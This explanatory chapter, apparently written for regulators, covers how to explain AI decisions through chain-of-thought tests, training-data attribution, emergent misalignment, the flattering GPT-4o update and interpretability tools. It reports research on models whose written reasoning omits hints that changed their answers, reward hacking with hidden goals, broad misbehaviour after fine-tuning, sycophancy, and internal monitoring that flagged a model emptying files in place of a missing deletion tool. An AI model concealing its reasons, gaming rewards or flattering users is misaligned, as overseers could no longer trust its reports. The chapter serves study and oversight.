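Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out what influenced the answer, even though it looks like the explanation a regulator wants and costs almost nothing to save. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut accuracy by up to 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever answer they had picked.

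In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with a version of the prompt replacement test. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

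The Anthropic team also studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in how its training scores answers. Even as training made models rely more on the hints, they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports the team's conclusion that monitoring written reasoning can flag unwanted behaviour but cannot rule it out.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate depended on both the hint and the model. Across models, it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better.

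| Hint | Cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first study and that the standard for an acknowledgement was broader. The rate also depends on the judge. A single AI judge produced the 69.7% figure, while a combination of keyword search and three other AI judges put the rate at 82.6% for the same answers. For Qwen3.5-27B,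 the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A regulator can learn very little from a faithfulness rate unless the developer also describes the hints and the judge.

Using a rougher keyword count, Young also found that the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning passages but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A regulator that reads only final answers would miss most of these mentions.

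In these tests the hint sits next to the question, whereas agents often pick up information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with clues to a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The clues had the same wording whether they came in the user's message or from a tool. The study checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the clue.

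All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed clues in the user's message less often. The lender's agent would get most of its information through tools, so its written reasoning might be less complete than a simple hint test would suggest.

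Some researchers think hint tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Woodward's distinction between falsity and omission supports this, since a model that cites the debt ratio but leaves out the neighbourhood may still have given a real reason. But an authority investigating discrimination needs to know whether the neighbourhood also influenced the decision.

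A model's written reasoning can also give the wrong cause for a choice. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30.

Asking the model to explain itself afterwards is no better. When a user's stated opinion had changed Qwen3-8B's verdict on a personal dispute, the model gave that opinion as the reason in only 1% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Each model predicted its own answers no better than the other model did after training on the same examples, so there was no sign that either had special access to its own reasons.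 A model's explanation of its own behaviour therefore deserves no more trust than a well-informed guess by another model.

### When written reasoning counts as evidence

Written reasoning is most useful when it contains something damaging. If the lender's model writes that an applicant lives in "a declining minority area", an authority has good grounds to investigate, even though the sentence does not prove that the area affected the result. A paired test like the one in the mortgage experiment could show whether it did.

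A model's written reasoning deserves more weight when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful in those cases, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model adding up 40 bank transactions probably relies on the running total it writes down, while one comparing a single debt ratio with a limit of about 40% may have settled on refusal before it writes a word.

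A tester can check whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by inserting mistakes into models' reasoning and checking whether their answers changed. In the lender's case, the tester could change a written total from $2,350 to $1,900 and let the model continue from there. If the model now recommends approval, the written total contributed to the refusal. If it still recommends refusal, the total may have had no effect.

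A factor that the written reasoning leaves out may still have influenced the answer. In Young's study, even the model that acknowledged hints most often failed to mention about one in ten of the hints that changed its answers. So a lender that wants to show its model ignored the applicant's neighbourhood has to change the neighbourhood in the applications and check whether the number of refusals changes.

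## Training data and fine-tuning choices

Changing the applications can show where the lender's model switches to refusal, but not why the limit is 40% rather than 45%. The most likely cause is the 3,000 recession files, in which officers had refused nearly everyone above 40%.

### Retraining without the suspect files

The most direct test is for the vendor to retrain the model without those 3,000 files, starting from the same general-purpose model and keeping every setting the same. The vendor also trains a comparison model without 3,000 random files, because a smaller dataset might change the limit by itself. Chance affects training, for example through the order of the files, so the vendor trains each version several times. The results might look like this.

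| Files used | Effective limit in five retrained models |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 39–41% |
| All but 3,000 chosen at random | 39–42% |
| All but the 3,000 recession files | 45–47% |

These results would show that the recession files lowered the limit by about six points, but not which feature of the files did so, since recession applicants may also have had different jobs or incomes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting influential training examples with rewriting the responses in them. The vendor could likewise keep the recession files and change only the officers' decisions.

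The cost of retraining a model depends on which stage is repeated. Repeating a fine-tuning run is affordable. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, retrained a model with 7 billion weights 12 times for each set of examples they removed. Repeating the original training of a general-purpose model is much less practical. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls retraining from scratch "intractable in most practical settings".

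Testing files one at a time is impractical even for the vendor. It would take 20,000 runs, and each would probably show almost no effect, because the model would still learn the same pattern from the other 2,999 recession files. So the vendor needs to suspect a group of files before it starts testing.

Regulators also need to decide which model they want explained. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of examples vary. An authority assessing the vendor would want to know what the vendor's procedure tends to produce, which can be found by averaging over several runs. An investigator asking about the model that refused the applicant needs the original starting weights and order of examples, so that only the data changes.

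### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. Frank Hampel developed the idea for robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

- *z* is a training example, such as one old loan file, and *z*′ is the output to explain, such as "refuse" for the applicant.
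- *θ\** is the full set of the model's weights at the end of training.
- *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a piece of text. A low loss on *z*′ means that the model considers "refuse" likely.
- ∇*L* is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased. The ᵀ turns the first list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of how each gradient of the average training loss changes as each weight changes. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole holds the weights in place, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.

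Read from right to left, the formula takes the push the loan file gives the weights, calculates how far the weights would move, and converts that movement into an effect on the output. A positive score means the file made "refuse" more likely. With *n* training examples, removing *z* should change the loss on *z*′ by about I/*n*.

A model with a single weight shows the arithmetic. It predicts one number, and its loss is half the squared error. Training it on 100 numbers with an average of 42 sets the weight to 42. The score estimates how one of those numbers, 52, affected the model's loss on 40. The gradients are 42 − 40 = 2 for the output and 42 − 52 = −10 for the training example, and *H* is 1, so the score is −20. The formula predicts that removing the 52 would change the loss by −20/100, or −0.200. Retraining the model without it changes the loss by −0.197.

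With a billion weights, *H* has a billion rows and a billion columns, far too many entries to store or invert. Barez and colleagues describe several ways around this:

- K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and replaces its part of *H* with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this means storing 32 million entries instead of 256 trillion. Roger Grosse and colleagues used a refined version, EK-FAC, to apply influence functions to large language models in 2023.
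- TRAK compresses the gradients at random and averages its estimates over a few trained models.
- TracIn does without *H*. It compares the gradients of the training example and the output at several points during training and adds up the results, so it works only if the developer saved copies of the model along the way.

The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss could fall no further, but developers usually stop earlier. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of *H* to make it invertible. The score then estimates how the model would change if it had to stay close to its current weights and predictions, which is not quite how it would change if the vendor retrained it.

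A simpler tool, OLMoTrace, searches the training data for passages that match an output word for word. It can reveal copying, but it would not help the applicant, because the word "refuse" appears in thousands of loan files.

### How accurate the estimates are

Sindlinger and colleagues checked three approximate methods against actual retraining. To test facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they removed the sentences that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, along with some that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the rest. For the facts that only the full model had learned, they examined the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential. At most 35% of those sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. The methods did better on some points of grammar, with a best result of 86%.

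The 35% figure may understate the method's accuracy, because many of the other sentences mentioned one half of the fact and may have contributed. The models were also small. Even so, an investigator could not assume that the top-ranked files included the ones that taught the model its behaviour.

Repetition makes it harder to trace what a model learned to particular training documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the fine-tuning documents. When one document stated each fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. The recession files are similar, since the model learns one pattern from thousands of them.

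Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the loss. The standard loss multiplies the gradient for each token (a word or part of a word) by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives it. If the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, this shrinks the token's gradient to a hundredth of its size, even if the token states the fact in question. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. The methods are still improving, and which one a developer chooses can determine which files appear responsible.

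MAGIC is far more accurate because it calculates the influence exactly, by working back through every step of the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted losses and those of retrained models. Older methods did no better than guessing. But the vendor would have to fix the starting weights and the order of the data. MAGIC also needs a separate calculation for every output, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this computation. Because MAGIC extrapolates from tiny changes, it may be less accurate for removing the recession files, which make up 15% of the vendor's data.

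For now, attribution is best used to identify training data that may have caused a behaviour, and retraining to confirm that it did. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claims about the data. A regulator could guard against this by agreeing the method with the vendor before anyone sees the results.

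### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Attribution starts with a known behaviour and traces it back to training data. A regulator that has only a list of datasets must guess what behaviour the data will produce. Two discoveries from 2025 show that such guesses can be badly wrong.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained unrequested and undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A dataset summary reading "6,000 Python exercises with solutions" would have been true but would not have indicated this behaviour.

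The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley's team also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. The broad misbehaviour did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or after fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to explain the result, and the context in which the model supplied them seemed to matter.

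The educational control now looks less reassuring. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples did misbehave when the test questions contained cues from its training. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% original insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. A tester who knew what was in the training data could have thought of testing with code, but one who didn't would probably have passed the model.

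The effect also occurs outside code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Each kind of bad advice led to broad misbehaviour, while correct advice on the same questions did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading a sample of the data.

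#### The same data with different results

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs, and three others became misaligned in one. Size does not fully explain the difference, because fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned every model that Paulo and colleagues tried, including some with only 1 to 3 billion weights.

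The length of training mattered too. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training partway through, so they cut the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of its original value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the coding performance. A developer's choice of settings can therefore determine whether the misbehaviour occurs, even when the data is identical.

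Superficial properties of the data can also mislead researchers. Wang and colleagues found that further training on about 200 harmless examples fully reversed the effect of the insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in a model trained on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. The rapid recovery was therefore partly due to the length of the safe answers, not just their content.

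#### Which examples mattered

Paulo and colleagues used attribution to test whether all harmful examples contributed equally. They fine-tuned a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, scored every example, and retrained without the 20% at either end of the ranking.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| 20% at random | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
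| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |

Removing the examples rated most harmful made no significant difference, so an inspector who read the files and threw out the most shocking ones might have achieved nothing. Removing examples by attribution worked better, but it reduced misalignment only modestly, because the remaining 80% of the examples were still enough to misalign the model.

The most influential examples differed between models. Scores from one model helped filter another model's data, but not as well as the second model's own scores. A vendor that switches to a new base model therefore cannot fully rely on its old analysis.

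Working with individual tokens had a much larger effect. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored each token in the training answers and kept the model from learning from the highest-scoring ones. Misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while ignoring an equal number of random tokens made no difference. In the Llama model, the high-scoring tokens had less to do with the subject of the bad advice than with how confidently the answers expressed it, a detail few dataset summaries would mention.

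### A trait carried by numbers

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could have found flaws in the training data. Later in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case they called subliminal learning, in which there were apparently no flaws to find.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining answers without giving it the instruction about the animal. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the one the teacher had been told to love.

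The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers carried patterns specific to one model rather than a hidden message that any reader could in principle decode. Later work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to the few positions where the teacher's choice of number differed from what the student would have predicted. Masking those positions during training stopped the transfer.

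In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Its rank determines how many weights are added. The researchers trained student models on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

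| LoRA rank | Answers that mentioned wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, removing the standard prompt that had accompanied the numbers in training reduced mentions of wolves from 50.4% to 12.9%.

An investigator should therefore not treat subliminal learning as a likely cause of every puzzling behaviour. But many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA, and companies often train models on text that other models wrote. If the vendor had used a model to summarise the old loan files, a list of datasets would include the summaries, but the investigator would also need to know which model wrote them and what instructions it had.

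### The over-flattering GPT-4o update

The best-documented commercial case of a training decision changing a model's behaviour is the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and later published two accounts of what went wrong.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The computer scientist Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin", but compared OpenAI's longer account of 2 May to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

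The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains a model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can measure correctness, helpfulness, safety or how much users like an answer. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets, and this weighting is a cause of the model's behaviour that would not appear in a list of training data.

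The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the handling of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that the user ratings had probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for different reasons:

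- Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured flattery.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Since flattery pleases people, this test was likely to reward the fault.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were positive, and later called that the wrong decision.

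The problem was clear to the company by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring the old version undid every change in the update at once. If the flattery stopped, something in the update had caused it, but the rollback could not show which part. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and reported no experiment that separated the changes. Such an experiment would retrain the model with every change except the thumbs-up signal, then compare how often this version and the full update flattered users.

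One such run might not settle the matter if, as OpenAI suspected, the changes did harm only in combination. Testing every combination of just three changes would mean comparing eight versions of the model, and the update contained more than three. At a minimum, the company could remove each change in turn from the complete update. If the flattery stopped when it removed only the thumbs-up signal, and also when it removed only the memory change, the two had probably worked together.

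The second account was useful even without this experiment. It gave other developers a specific risk to check for, that rewarding users' approval can produce flattery, and it identified a missing test. OpenAI promised to add measures of flattery to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a launch.

### What a regulator gains

An authority could learn from a dataset summary, like the one EU law requires for general-purpose models, that the vendor used 20,000 loan files, some from a recession. It could object to the files on privacy or copyright grounds, but it would not know whether training on them had lowered the limit. The cases of insecure code and animal preferences suggest that it could not find out by reading the files.

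An internal feature, such as the pattern for an overstretched borrower, would show how the model treats debt after training. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, linked emergent misalignment to a pattern that represents a toxic character. An engineer can suppress such a pattern in one model, but the next model the vendor trains on the same files may learn it again.

If retraining confirms that the recession files lowered the limit, the authority can then require the vendor to leave the files out or give them less weight, and check that the limit rises. It can find other lenders whose models learned from the same files and test those models. It can also ask who decided to include the files and whether that person had reason to expect the result.

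A dataset summary also does not show what a model was trained to predict. The vendor trained this one to match past officers' decisions, but it could have used the same files to predict repayment. Training a second model to predict repayment would show how much the choice mattered, though only roughly, because nobody knows whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid.

This kind of explanation does little for the applicant, and it does not prove that anyone acted wrongly. The officers may have had good reasons to be cautious in a recession. If the vendor made a mistake, it was to keep that caution in place after the economy improved.

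### Records to keep

These tests are possible only if the developer has kept what it needs to repeat the training. The experiments above suggest that it should keep at least the following.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the base model and the starting values of any added weights | Retraining from the same point |
| The training files, their order and any that the developer filtered out | Removing or rewriting suspect files while everything else stays the same |
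| Settings such as the learning rate, number of steps, LoRA rank and random seeds | Separating the effect of the data from the effect of the settings |
| The system prompts and text formats used in training | Testing for behaviour that appears only with familiar cues |
| Saved copies of the model from several points in training | Finding when a behaviour appeared, and using methods such as TracIn |
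| The model and instructions that produced any machine-written data | Checking whether a trait came from another model |
| The aim of training, each reward signal and its weight, with the reason for every change and the person who approved it | Testing the decision and finding out who was responsible |
| Test results before release, including testers' doubts | Establishing what the developer knew |

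Storing saved copies of the model costs a firm like the vendor little. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so eight copies would fit on an ordinary hard drive. With LoRA, the vendor needs to save only the added weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes per copy, so its developer could reasonably keep fewer.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle, since the loan files describe thousands of people's finances. If the vendor deleted the files and kept only a digital fingerprint of each one, the fingerprints would later prove whether a particular file had been in the dataset, but nobody could retrain a model on them. A regulator that wants the retraining test to remain available has to make the vendor keep the files under tight security for a set period, then delete them.

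The vendor may also never have had some of these records. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not reveal the details of its procedure, and Schreiber and Goldstein could not get intermediate copies of GPT-4o. A vendor that used such a service could hand over its files and the settings it chose, but only the company running the service could repeat the training exactly. A duty to keep records would have to cover that company as well.

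## Neurons, internal features and circuits

Anyone who holds the finished model's weights can run it on an application and record its internal activity, even if nobody can repeat the training run. The hard part is turning millions of recorded numbers into a statement that someone else can check.

### Why one neuron explains little

Neurons in language models often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A neuron that responded to a single concept would be easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is highly active at the word "blue", nearly inactive elsewhere, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes it.

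The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activity across many neurons. Suppose one part of the lender's model had only two neurons and represented three facts about applicants.

| Fact | Activity of neuron 1 | Activity of neuron 2 |
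|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt | 1 | 0 |
| Recent change of job | 0 | 1 |
| Self-employment | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Neuron 1 is active both for applicants with heavy debts and for self-employed applicants, so an investigator cannot tell from its activity alone which fact mattered. In a real model with thousands of neurons, there is room for many more directions than neurons, with little overlap between the directions. Superposition, the idea that models use these directions to represent more concepts than they have neurons, is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, can arise even in networks with enough neurons for every concept. Whatever makes neurons polysemantic, a direction is usually a better unit of explanation than a neuron.

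### Sparse autoencoders

To find these directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few internal features from a large dictionary. In its standard form it computes

z = σ(W₁h + b)  and  ĥ = W₂z

- *h* is the model's activity at one point, as a list of numbers.
- *z* lists the strength of every internal feature in the dictionary. It is several times as long as *h*, but most of its entries should be zero.
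- *W*₁, *b* and *W*₂ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ is a function that typically turns negative values into zero.
- Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one internal feature, and *ĥ* is the activity rebuilt from those directions.

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large collection of text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activity. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that total. In the two-neuron example, activity of (0.71, 0.71) could mean self-employment at strength 1, or heavy debt and a job change at strength 0.71 each. Both rebuild the activity perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the single feature and 1.42λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature.

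That preference can produce a wrong answer. An applicant with moderately heavy debts and a fairly recent job change would cause the same activity, and the autoencoder would describe her as self-employed. Barez and colleagues think some overlap of this kind is probably unavoidable in large language models.

Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or by having a language model read them. The name is therefore an interpretation, and the feature may not match it exactly. For example, a feature that seems to detect words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. In a larger dictionary of features, one feature for "bank" may split into one for investment banks and another for river banks.

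The dictionary can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same data from a different random start. Often fewer than half of the features stay the same, according to Barez and colleagues. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. A second analyst studying the lender's model might find no feature for an overstretched borrower, or might find separate features for card debt and car loans.

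### Activation patching

A model's activity can contain information that the model never uses. Activation patching tests whether a part matters by replacing its activity with activity from another run. The tester runs the lender's model on the application with the 47% debt ratio and on a copy with a ratio of 38%. The tester then runs the original application again, but with one part's activity taken from the 38% run. The effect of that part is

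s = M(original run) − M(patched run)

where *M* is a measure of the output. Here it could be the model's score for "refuse" minus its score for "approve", so that a positive number means refusal. The results might look like this.

| Activity taken from the 38% run | *M* | Effect *s* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | |
| One neuron | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| The "overstretched borrower" feature | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Everything | −2.0 | 5.0 |

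The neuron hardly matters. The feature reverses the recommendation on its own and accounts for four of the five points between the two runs.

Researchers also use patching to look for circuits. One method works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn and discards those with little effect. A quicker method estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients. The circuit that remains rarely accounts for all the variation in the behaviour, and Barez and colleagues put the typical share at 60–80%.

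Patching shows that a part matters, but not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon recover their song. The brief silencing had disrupted the song mainly by disturbing other regions downstream. Similarly, when researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

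The tester's choices also affect the result. If the replacement activity came from an applicant with a lower debt ratio and a longer employment history, the measured effect would combine the effects of both differences. Hu and colleagues note that the choice of output measure can change the result too.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of the internal features that led to one particular output. The method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, and its companion, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

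1. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons, built from 30 million internal features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what the neurons in each layer would produce.
2. They ran a prompt through this replacement, with corrections for its errors. They kept the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, fixed.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, removed the weak contributions and grouped related features by hand.
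4. They tested the resulting map by suppressing features in the original model.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the explanation that the model first identified the state was true but incomplete.

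The method can also detect influences that a model's text does not reveal. Other researchers had trained a model to raise its scores by exploiting the supposed biases of a scoring system, and had penalised it for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 of their test conversations. After listing law schools, the model urged the user to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 continuations and to vote in 56%. When Lindsey's team suppressed the bias features, these figures fell to 6% and 0%. This is stronger evidence than the model's own account could have provided, although the team knew about the hidden goal before looking for it.

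Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. A lender that relied on the method to explain every loan it refuses could be unable to give most of the refused applicants a useful answer.

The replacement is also only an approximation. Barez and colleagues report that when such a replacement fully took the place of an 18-layer model's neurons, without corrections, the resulting model's most likely next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Because the method takes attention as given, the graph cannot explain why the model used one part of a file and ignored another. That would be the main question for an applicant whose letter about a paid-off car loan had no effect.

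### Persona features in GPT-4o

A feature can be easier to establish than a whole circuit. The best example concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain. Retraining experiments had shown which data caused it, but not why the misbehaviour spread so far beyond that data.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activity on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. They picked out 1,000 features, mainly those whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the model's activity or subtracting it. Ten of these features strongly affected misalignment.

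One of the strongest features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them less misaligned. The team limited how strongly they steered the models so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, which makes it less likely that the steering had just broken the model.

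Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened a character likely to give such advice, which also brought out that character's other behaviour. This explanation is incomplete, because steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Other features, including one for sarcasm, could produce those errors.

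The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when behavioural tests still found no misalignment. A developer that ran only those tests would have seen no reason to check the data.

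Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could trigger it reliably and had a model from just before a short fine-tuning run. In a partial test without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features whose activation had risen most, but somebody would have had to recognise its importance.

Later work strengthens the causal claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a persona pattern from a model before fine-tuning makes it misaligned, so the pattern cannot simply be a by-product of the misbehaviour. It also compares changing this pattern with changing random patterns of matching size, to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. The study cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models developed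 nearly the same internal pattern.

### Internal evidence before a release

Developers have begun to use such features when they assess new models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, describes how the company monitored features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It regularly sampled records of training episodes and flagged any in which a feature's peak activity reached the top 1% of a reference set. An automated process removed innocent cases, such as fiction in which a character lied, and staff reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

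In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. As it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The label describes the kind of text that activates the feature and does not show that the model felt guilty. Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, so a check of the outcome alone could have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes might teach the model to ignore restrictions. The company says it sometimes corrected training problems that the monitoring had found.

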